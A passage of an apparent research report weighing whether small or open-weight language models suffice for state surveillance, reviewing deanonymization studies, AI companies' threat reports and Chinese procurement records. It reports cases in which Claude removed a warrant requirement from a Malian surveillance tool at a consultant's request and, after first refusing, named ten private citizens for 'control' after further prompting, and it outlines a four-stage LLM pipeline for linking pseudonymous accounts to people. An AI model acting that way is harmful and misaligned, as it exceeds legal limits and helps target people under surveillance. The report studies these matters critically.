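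The results fit this explanation. Of the features that Makhlouf and colleagues examined, the amount of training data was most strongly associated with accuracy. The association was weaker for the amount of text a model can take in at once, and least consistent for the number of layers.

Larger models were still more accurate within the same model family. Accuracy rose substantially from the 7-billion-parameter to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from the 8-billion to the 14-billion version of Qwen3. These are the fairest comparisons in the study because models in a family share much of their design and training.

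Newer model families combine more training data, the ability to take in longer texts and better training methods, so a comparison of only ten models can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that the individual effects are hard to isolate. Even without knowing the cause, an agency can replace an old model with a newer one of the same size and probably get better guesses on the same computer.

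### Linking an account to a person

Knowing that a writer is a Muslim man of about 30 in Doha leaves many thousands of candidates, and linking accounts narrows them to one. This task was left open for "Iván" in the first section. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of it.

The first test used an AI agent that could search the web. The researchers took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct.

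Each search cost between $1 and $4, so searching for the owners of 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a small agency could afford. Searching for the owners of 100 million accounts would cost $100 million to $400 million, about the same as the earlier estimates for reading the whole country's text messages for a year.

Lermen and colleagues describe the agent as state of the art but did not publish its configuration, so this result can't show how much a weaker model would find. Their second method is more informative because it splits the work into four stages. The models varied from test to test:

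| Stage | What it does | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Turns a person's posts into a short profile | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Search | Finds the most similar profiles in a large pool | Embedding models from Google and OpenAI |
| Reasoning | Picks the likeliest candidate and checks the match | Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Calibration | Scores each match so that the user can drop doubtful ones | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini |

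An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can quickly compare texts by meaning. None of the models in the table is open-weight, but several are cheap. The first two stages amount to summarizing and searching, which companies routinely do with many kinds of software.

### What the reasoning stage adds

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows the share of people they matched correctly when they set the system so that 90, 98 or 99 percent of the matches it made were right. The older method is adapted from a 2008 study that identified Netflix users from their film ratings.

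| Method | 90 percent precision | 98 percent precision | 99 percent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method without language models | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Search alone | 26.3 percent | 16.1 percent | 4.4 percent |
| Search, then reasoning at low effort | 55.0 percent | 44.8 percent | 36.0 percent |
| Search, then reasoning at high effort | 54.2 percent | 50.0 percent | 45.1 percent |

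At 99 percent precision, reasoning raised the number of correct matches from about 43 to about 445. Most of this gain came at low effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. High effort added another 9 percentage points at the strictest precision threshold and nothing at 90 percent precision.

How much a strong model matters depends on how many mistakes the user can accept. An intelligence agency that only wants leads to check might be satisfied with 90 percent precision, at which search alone finds a quarter of the people. A government that wanted to link millions of accounts automatically would have much more use for a model that is rarely wrong.

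The jump from 4.4 to 45.1 percent overstates what reasoning alone contributes, because the researchers also changed how they measured confidence. With search alone, they used the gap between the best and second-best matches. With reasoning, they used GPT-5.2's own confidence score. Some of the improvement therefore comes from knowing which matches to discard. A couple of confident mistakes can also change the 45.1 percent figure considerably, because at 99 percent precision, 445 correct matches allow only four or five wrong ones. In a separate analysis of pool size, the paper reports 33 percent for the same method at the same precision with all 89,000 candidates.

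Lermen and colleagues came closest to testing a weaker model with a set of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community. They compared two ways of ranking the matches that GPT-5.2 had already confirmed. At 99 percent precision, ranking by GPT-5.2's own confidence scores identified 3.1 percent of users, while ranking by comparisons from the smaller GPT-5 mini identified 0.7 percent. This suggests that a weaker model is worse at spotting doubtful matches, although the gap also reflects the different ranking methods. They did not repeat the main test with a weaker model in place of GPT-5.2.

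GPT-5 mini, a cheap model, could not improve on GPT-5.2's judgment, but it helped improve on raw similarity scores in another test, which matched older and newer comments by the same Reddit users. Search put the right profile on a short list for about 80 percent of the users. Gemini 3 Pro then chose from the list, and GPT-5 mini ranked the choices. Together they identified a third of the users at 99 percent precision, about twice as many as search alone.

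The amount of shared information mattered more than effort. In the film test, high effort raised recall at 90 percent precision from 5.2 to 8.5 percent. The method found 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places, compared with 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### People who had already named themselves

The researchers needed to know the right answers to score these tests, so they chose Hacker News users who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. These users had little reason to hide where they worked or studied. Someone who posts under a false name to avoid the police would presumably reveal less. Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

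They also tried the agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their research in interviews that Anthropic published with identifying details removed. It appeared to identify nine, or 27 percent, compared with 67 percent on Hacker News. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand because there was no answer key. The agent gave no name for 22 scientists, and the paper does not separate refusals from cases where the agent was unsure.

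Lermen and colleagues argue that the bias affects recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, because they see no reason why a careful system would guess wrongly more often about ordinary users. They may be right, but precision would still fall because the agent would make fewer correct identifications. If it made 25 mistakes again in a group of 338 people who were more guarded, but correctly identified only 23 of them, its precision would be 48 percent instead of 90.

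Another difficulty is that the person sought may not be in the pool at all. Every person in the LinkedIn test had a matching account. In practice, an agency often won't know whether a suspect has one. The paper gives a formula for this case:

precision = (*m* × *r*) / (*m* × *r* + *m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

Here *m* is the share of people sought who have an account in the pool. Of those people, the system matches a share *r* to the right account and a share *w* to the wrong one. It also wrongly matches a share *f* of the people with no account in the pool. When *m* is small, precision depends almost entirely on *f*, which is the base-rate problem again.

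Lermen and colleagues apply this formula to the older and newer Reddit comments and estimate that the system would still find at least 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. That requires *f* to be no more than about one in a million. The test included 5,000 people with no match, which is too few to show that *f* is that low. The researchers must have seen no false matches at that setting, because a single one would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4 percent. But finding none among 5,000 people is consistent with a rate as high as 0.06 percent, at which precision would be about 1.5 percent.

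### Naming a writer from a single text

A newer study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), asked models to name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. One set of texts contained about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

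Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews, and its Opus 5.5 did so for 49 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was right for 38 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in this part of the study, was right for 5 percent. It also had the highest average reported confidence, so an agency using it would have little warning of which names were wrong.

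Models can identify who wrote a text only if they learned that person's writing in training. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76 percent of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none by people unfamiliar to it. On Reddit, it identified the commenter for 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but for only 2 percent by people with no recent activity there. A columnist or prolific blogger is therefore much more exposed than Iván, who messages friends and publishes nothing.

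Model size probably matters more for this task than for most others in this report, because larger models memorize more of their training data. Makhlouf and colleagues measured memorization separately by counting the real email addresses that models reproduced from that data. They compared two models trained on the same data, one about nine times larger than the other. The larger model produced 263 addresses per run, and the smaller produced 6.

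Memory also complicates the results on linking accounts. Lermen and colleagues suggest that their system can't have relied on memory alone, because it improved when the model reasoned for longer. But Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning can also help a model recall what it has memorized. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8 to 38 percent on Reddit users it had memorized only slightly, and hardly changed on those it had memorized well. So GPT-5.2 may have recalled some Hacker News users as well as comparing their profiles, and a smaller model would be worse at recalling them.

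DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a poor stand-in for open models in general. In another test, Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text and come up with its ideas, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest scores of the four leading open models they compared. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested author identification with two older open models of about 70 billion parameters, run offline. It describes its results as a conservative estimate of what more capable systems could do.

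### Whether open models can now do the reasoning

An open model would only need to match GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, to replace it in the linking test. In early 2026, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that is still true, some open models should now be about as capable as GPT-5.2.

The human-or-AI test allows a direct comparison. GPT-5.2 was right about both the writing and the ideas in 59 percent of documents. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, reached 63 percent, and Fable 5.2 reached 91 percent. An open model small enough for a workstation was also close to GPT-5.2 when Desai and colleagues scored the two questions separately:

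| Model | Who wrote the text | Who had the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94 percent | 97 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 83 percent | 79 percent |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 78 percent | 73 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 75 percent | 80 percent |

Spotting AI writing and deciding whether two profiles belong to one person are different tasks, but both require a model to weigh many small clues in a text. Newer models may be better at spotting AI writing simply because they were trained on more of it. But the results give no sign that GPT-5.2 had an ability that open models still lack.

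A large open model could therefore probably do the reasoning stage about as well as GPT-5.2 did. A model on a single workstation might come close at 90 percent precision, where extra effort made no difference, but would be more likely to fall short at 99 percent. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data to discourage misuse, so other researchers can't simply rerun the test with an open model. An intelligence agency that already knows who owns some accounts could run a similar test on its own records.

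## What AI companies' threat reports show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about customers they have caught misusing their services. These give some evidence of whether people actually use small or open-weight models for surveillance, which controlled tests can't show. In three cases, people apparently used or planned to use models on their own hardware for surveillance analysis, and used ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for coding, design or paperwork. In several others, people used Claude for the analysis itself. The reports can't show which arrangement is more common, because the companies mostly see what happens on their own services.

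### What a company can see

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what customers type and upload, and what the model answers. Customers often use a model for several jobs at once, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) explains that this helps investigators connect activities that look unrelated from outside. Axios quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that the way people use its models sometimes gives a glimpse of what they are doing elsewhere on the internet.

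OpenAI can't see how police use a downloaded copy of Llama on their own server unless someone mentions it to ChatGPT. In one case, OpenAI suggested that the operators of open-source models could help assess the harm, but the operator of a locally run model is the person under investigation.

The published cases are also a small selection. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind. The company describes only a few cases in detail and chooses them because they are notable or new.

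Many of these cases are influence operations, in which people secretly post messages to sway opinion or harass critics. Writing fake comments is not surveillance analysis, even if the same office also monitors the people it harasses. This report uses influence operations only as evidence about monitoring, profiling, translation, or how users respond to a refusal.

### A monitoring tool that named Llama

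In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, connected to a tool for monitoring social media. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said the tool was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind that the company had found.

Some of the operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the tool. The pitches claimed that it searched X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these claims.

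Another account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often specified the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the model for analyzing posts and generating text. Meta is therefore the other, unnamed American lab in OpenAI's summary of the case. The account also referred to Qwen and DeepSeek models, but OpenAI mentions them alongside separate code for analyzing malware, so they may be unrelated to the monitoring tool.

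Llama 3.1 8B did badly in the earlier tests on censored tweets and terrorist attacks when it was given only instructions. Finding a public call to demonstrate is much easier, because the organizers want people to understand it. The developer may have thought a weak model was good enough for that, or may have used it only to try out the code. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone ever ran the tool.

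The operators also used ChatGPT for some analysis. They uploaded screenshots of English-language documents, including announcements of protests for Uyghur rights, and asked it to translate and explain them. They seem to have done this by hand, judging by the pattern of requests.

### Proposals for monitoring systems

The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) mostly involved planning. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would search six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI saw no sign that the user did any monitoring with ChatGPT.

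A second user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people on a list were traveling. It might not need a language model, because ordinary database software can match two lists of names. OpenAI did not know what technology the user had in mind or whether anyone built the system.

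Other users tried to investigate particular people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the funding sources nor the organizers' names. OpenAI concluded that these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own, not institutions adopting it.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

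OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes what happened after ChatGPT refused a user's request. In mid-October 2025, the user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. She became Japan's first female prime minister soon afterwards.

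The user already had an outline with six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- attacking her position on immigration, including through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents;
- stirring up anger about the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from China;
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

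ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report's five main topics broadly matched the outline, but it left out Inner Mongolia. It also claimed the operation had launched several hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched for that phrase and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. Several of the accounts posting it were new, and the posts did not appear to come from ChatGPT. Hardly anyone saw the posts. By late November, no video on one YouTube channel connected with the campaign had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

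The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign. The user had supplied the main ideas and lost only ChatGPT's help with developing them, which colleagues or another model could have provided. The campaign's poor results don't show that the refusal weakened it, because influence operations with AI-written posts often fail too.

The user's editing requests damaged the operation more than the refusal did. In them, the user described "cyber special operations" with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, and OpenAI matched some to real events. In 2023, for example, someone flooded the Chinese internet with a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. The user also described Chinese operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States.

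If OpenAI had closed the account as soon as ChatGPT refused, it would not have seen the status report on Takaichi. A company that quickly bans suspicious users stops them from using its model but can no longer see what they do next.

In October 2026, internal paperwork exposed another influence operation, run by a Russian group working in Latin America. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group use its models to create campaign material.

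### The claim about local models

The Chinese user's reports also described using AI for surveillance analysis (monitoring, profiling and translation). OpenAI concluded that this work appeared to rely mainly on locally run open-weight models, many of them Chinese. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish whether small models were enough. It describes experiments, without specifying which model did which task, how often it was right, or whether the teams kept using it. YOLOv8 is an object detector, so it could not have read messages. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 needs a server in its full form but also has smaller versions, so the names alone don't show whether the teams used small models.

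OpenAI could not confirm the claim. It matched other statements by the user to real online activity, which suggests that the user had inside knowledge of the operation but is not evidence about the software. An official writing to superiors may also exaggerate how modern a unit is. The reports listed internal documentation among the tasks done with AI, yet this user used ChatGPT to edit documents. The local models may have written less well, or the user may have found ChatGPT easier to reach.

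The earlier reports that OpenAI cited as support add little. The February 2025 case involved code that may never have run. In the other case, from October 2025, hackers used ChatGPT to research how DeepSeek could automate phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). Chinese documents that mention police use of DeepSeek are better evidence, because they don't depend on what one ChatGPT user wrote.

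OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people see open-weight models, which compete with its own. It presents its products as "democratic AI" and contrasts them with authoritarian uses of AI in China. This doesn't suggest that OpenAI invented the user's claim, but it is a reason to check how the company later described it. In February, OpenAI attributed the information to one user and acknowledged that it could not confirm which models the teams had tried. Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) dropped those qualifications and stated, without new evidence, that China's strategy "emphasizes the use of locally deployed Chinese open-weights models".

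### Why use an American model at all

The June 2026 report mainly concerns two influence operations, but the users behind one group of accounts asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system to monitor online opinion. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The users had also asked for assessments of the risks posed by protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, and these requests used language typical of China's public security system.

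OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from China, so these users hid their location with VPNs, services that route internet traffic through another country. They could have downloaded a Chinese model instead, and OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American one. They may have found ChatGPT better, or they may have lacked the hardware or staff to run a large model themselves.

Anyone satisfied with a local model has no reason to open a ChatGPT account, and so would never appear in OpenAI's reports. The cases in those reports therefore don't show that open models are inadequate.

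### Mali's locally run platform

Anthropic has published the clearest case of a surveillance system designed to use local models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Lakana 360, a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude for most of the engineering.

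The platform collected call records, text messages and voice calls. It could recognize a person's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who used encryption. Another component used a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from that component, although Malian law requires a court order before some of the records can be disclosed.

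The finished platform ran entirely on local hardware with local models, so it kept working after Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) presents this as an example of an operation surviving a ban. Anthropic's description suggests that local models were part of the design rather than something the government switched to after losing Claude.

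This is stronger evidence than the status reports from China, because Anthropic could see the software that Claude was helping to build. It still does not show how well the local models worked. Anthropic does not name them, give their size, or publish any dossiers to compare with the underlying records.

The case also shows that a surveillance user may need a strong model only while building the software, and that a weaker model may be enough to run it afterward. Building software for three mobile networks is much harder than summarizing one person's calls. An AI company that restricts its coding model might therefore delay such a project, but the restriction would not affect software that is already running.

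### When Claude did the analysis

In other cases from the first seven months of 2026, Claude read the material itself:

| User, as Anthropic describes it | Material | What Claude produced |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial vendor building a platform to profile people in Iran and the Persian Gulf | Social media posts, in batches of about 25 | Each poster's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings |
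| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Chat from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Links between accounts, and profiles of Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to pressure |
| Chinese office monitoring religious groups | Sources in several languages | Chinese-language dossiers on clergy, activists and private citizens |
| Probable contractor for Chinese government clients | 15 to 30 or more news articles a day | Briefings that scored each item for political sensitivity |
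| Unit linked to Iranian security agencies | 155,216 tweets | A list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts |

The religious affairs office once employed many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, a single office using an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. It's unclear how many are accurate or how anyone uses them.

Open models could probably do some of this work. In the tests described earlier, models running on a laptop sorted text almost as well as Claude Sonnet, and a workstation could easily handle 30 articles a day. Linking accounts across platforms is harder, and so is corresponding in a language the user doesn't know. In the Syrian case, a user who knew no Arabic had Claude write messages to potential informants in Syrian dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. A small model might make mistakes that expose the user. Anthropic did not test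 whether an open model could have done any of these jobs.

The surveillance cases all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its newer Fable or Mythos models. Axios concludes that governments didn't need Anthropic's strongest models to expand their surveillance, which is fair for the cases in the report. But Opus is far more capable than any model that runs on a laptop, so these cases suggest that models somewhat below the frontier are enough, but provide little evidence about small ones.

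Claude refused some surveillance requests but helped with others. It declined several requests from the user targeting Uyghurs in Syria, including some for help with covert interrogation. It also refused to process a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In an Iranian case, it refused explicit requests for profiling but often helped build surveillance software, which can look like ordinary programming. Whether such refusals reduce surveillance overall depends partly on what users do after being refused.

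Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when safeguards or bans got in their way too much. He gave no numbers, and Anthropic normally can't track users after they leave. His statement also fits the company's political aims. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic accused foreign labs of training their models on Claude's answers, warned that the resulting models could be used for mass surveillance, and repeated its call for stronger export controls. The Mali account is more persuasive because it gives details and shows a limit of Anthropic's own enforcement.

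### What Google can see outside its own model

Google's reports deal mainly with hacking. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* describes the case closest to surveillance, in which a Chinese group used Google's Gemini model to compile information about particular people in Pakistan and about separatist organizations in several countries. Google shut down the group's access and acknowledged that the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan.

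Like OpenAI, Google has learned about operations from requests for help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian hacking group that asked Gemini to fix a program containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on evidence from beyond Google's own model, including the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins at other organizations. In 2025, Google's researchers examined malware that Russian government hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware prompted an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to write commands for collecting files. It accessed the model through Hugging Face, which hosts open models, probably with stolen credentials.

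That case shows an open model in practical use for a state, which would not have appeared in OpenAI's or Gemini's logs. Investigators could find it because malware has to reach the victim's computer, where they can copy it. A program that reads intercepted messages stays on the agency's own server, so the people under surveillance never receive anything investigators could examine.

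## What procurement records, official documents and reporting show

Chinese police forces have begun to use open-weight models from DeepSeek, though most of the evidence concerns announcements, pilots and paperwork. Chinese cities are also buying cameras and local computers that run AI models whose makers are undisclosed. In the United States, immigration officers have used language models since 2025 to summarize tips and pull addresses from records, but the government does not name the models. Hardly any of these sources include a test of how well a system works, so they are much better evidence of demand for the systems than of their quality.

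### Plans, purchases and use

Many recent Chinese patent applications concern predicting unrest, and China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes the variety of models they propose using. A company in Shenzhen proposed using one of Meta's Llama models to find "negative sentiment" on social media, mainly to detect natural disasters and problems with city infrastructure. Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports about people's personalities and emotional states. Other applications mention DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie or iFlytek's Spark. The inventors evidently thought that several models, open and closed, could do these tasks, but a patent application can describe a system that doesn't exist yet, and it is unclear how many of these systems the police will ever use.

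A procurement notice is stronger evidence, because a buyer has set aside money and listed requirements. But it describes what the buyer wants before anything has been delivered. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analyzed some 76,000 Chinese notices and related documents from 2004 to 2020 and still described the technology's effectiveness as uncertain. Vendors also have a reason to exaggerate. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* describes an industry conference, attended by many senior police officials, where it was hard to tell which of the advertised systems worked.

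Agencies' own announcements are better evidence of actual use, but officials like to sound modern and rarely publish results. The table shows how far each main case had progressed.

| User | Task | Model | Where it runs | Stage | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiyuan County police, China | Tracing suspects and vehicles | DeepSeek, version undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced as working | None |
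| Hangzhou city government, China | Processing city data | DeepSeek-R1 | Undisclosed | Announced as working | None |
| Fujian prisons, China | Linking prisoners' records | DeepSeek, version undisclosed | Undisclosed | Under construction in 2025 | None |
| Chinese local police | Searching footage, raising alerts | Undisclosed | Cameras or local computers | Purchases, some routine use | "Saves a lot of time" |
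| US immigration enforcement | Summarizing and sorting tips | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Routine use since May 2025 | None |
| US immigration enforcement | Extracting addresses | Undisclosed | Palantir's cloud service | Routine use since June 2025 | None |
| Flock, for US police | Searching by pattern of movement | Undisclosed | At least partly on Flock's servers | Testing | None |
| Israeli military intelligence | Answering questions about intercepts | Its own | Undisclosed | In training in late 2024 | None |

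### DeepSeek in Chinese policing

DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments in China had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank's count cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Most of the uses Thome describes were public services, such as a chatbot for questions about city administration and a system for dispatching emergency crews. Thome found no evidence at that point that the government was using DeepSeek for surveillance.

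Some Chinese police forces have announced that they use open-weight models. In February 2025, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, posted that their DeepSeek platform could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle features to help decide where to send officers. The same month, Hangzhou announced that DeepSeek's R1 model was helping to process data in its "City Brain", a system that pools information for running the city. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and mention many similar announcements by local police, but they judge that generative AI in city brains is still at a fairly early stage.

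In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) also found that police were trying out DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the spot. Most of these uses were pilots, and local police still relied heavily on manpower.

Two of the study's more specific claims are weakly sourced. Cheung and Lau state that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is plausible, but they cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024, before R1 existed. They also say police already embed DeepSeek in video surveillance to analyze faces, vehicles and crowds, but the article they cite, from a Chinese policing journal, is about what AI could contribute. R1 reads only text, so another program would first have to turn the footage into words or labels.

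The sceptics in the study are mainly military. Researchers at an army academy thought R1 was too large for small drones, and warned that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or overaggressive advice on targets. They called V3 more compact, although the full versions of the two models are the same size. Other defense researchers complained that response times were uneven and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Some analysts feared that an enemy could manipulate open models more easily. Chinese writers on policing acknowledged concerns about data security, bias and transparency, but Cheung and Lau cite no police test of DeepSeek's accuracy.

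The announcements don't show whether small models are enough, because they don't give the model's size. A county police force could run one of R1's smaller versions on a workstation, or use the full model through a provincial data center. Thome reports that many parts of China lack computing power, which gives poorer counties a reason to choose a smaller version.

These studies date from 2025, and use has probably become more routine since. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, describes language models as taking over the "back-end" work of sifting data for police command centers. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report (Rinaldi and Mei, November 2026), also finds that the Communist Party relies increasingly on AI for internal security. But it describes this reliance as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has centralized politically but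 not unified in practice. If the main obstacle is that departments don't share their data, a stronger model would help only a little.

### Prosecutors and prisons

Chinese prosecutors and prisons use some of the same models to analyze people's records. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners, a database of people and the connections among them. The graph draws on communication records, family background and risk assessments, and officials want to use it to predict behavior. This resembles the linking task in the first section, but with far fewer candidates, because a prison already knows who its inmates are and doesn't have to find the right person in a whole population.

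According to Ryan and colleagues, a system that iFlytek developed for Anhui province reportedly cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent. The system handles common offenses such as theft and dangerous driving. This is one of the few figures for time saved, but it doesn't show whether the reviews are as good as before, and prosecutors could be saving time by checking less.

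Shanghai's system makes its model's mistakes harder to correct. A prosecutor who disagrees with the model's recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and fill out an approval form for a superior, which takes more work than agreeing. A weak model can therefore have a large influence in such an office, even though a person formally makes every decision.

### Censorship and minority languages

Online censorship is the best-documented case of AI in routine use. Software scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Chinese companies still hire people to read posts. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 advertisements for these jobs from 2025. Most of the jobs were for recent graduates, and the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month.

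The software handles the clear cases and passes the rest to reviewers, who read the satire, coded language and references that have only just become sensitive. This division of work fits the test results for disguised language, where even large models missed many of the coded words. Reviewers' low wages also make a weaker model more acceptable, because a company can afford to have people check more of the doubtful posts.

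The reviewers' decisions then help improve the software. Many job advertisements ask reviewers to report mistakes and new slang to the engineers. Obeying the law therefore gives Chinese platforms a daily supply of the kind of training data that let small models beat GPT-4o in the study of blocked tweets.

Customers can also buy censorship as a finished product. Baidu sells a system powered by its Ernie models that screens text, images, sound and video, as a cloud service or as software on the customer's own servers. Customers can therefore keep their data in-house without building their own system around an open model. Tencent sells similar tools to smaller companies.

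Ready-made models are less useful in China's minority languages. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly for effective monitoring. They attribute this to the small number of speakers in China, including about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, which gives companies little reason to invest. This explanation is less convincing for Korean, since models can learn from the large amount of text that South Koreans write.

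The Chinese government is paying to fill the gap. A state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages, and its stated aims include a platform for monitoring and controlling public opinion. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model onto servers with Huawei's AI chips. These are mostly plans and research projects. Companies still advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur or Tibetan, which suggests that the software can't yet do this work without them.

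### Camera upgrades in China

The clearest sign that small models are used for surveillance comes from cameras, although the buyers and sellers don't name the models. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times report, is based on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. Hikvision and Huawei now sell products with built-in vision and language models that can process footage at the camera. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching video. Hikvision's previous system could find footage automatically only if the officer already had a picture to match.

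Some local governments keep their old cameras and replace the servers that connect them to the central data center. The new machines, which the industry calls "AI PCs", analyze the video on site and reduce cloud computing costs. A model that runs on a camera chip or a local computer like this is small by the hardware definition in the first section. It may or may not be open-weight, but either way the police don't depend on an account that a foreign AI company could close.

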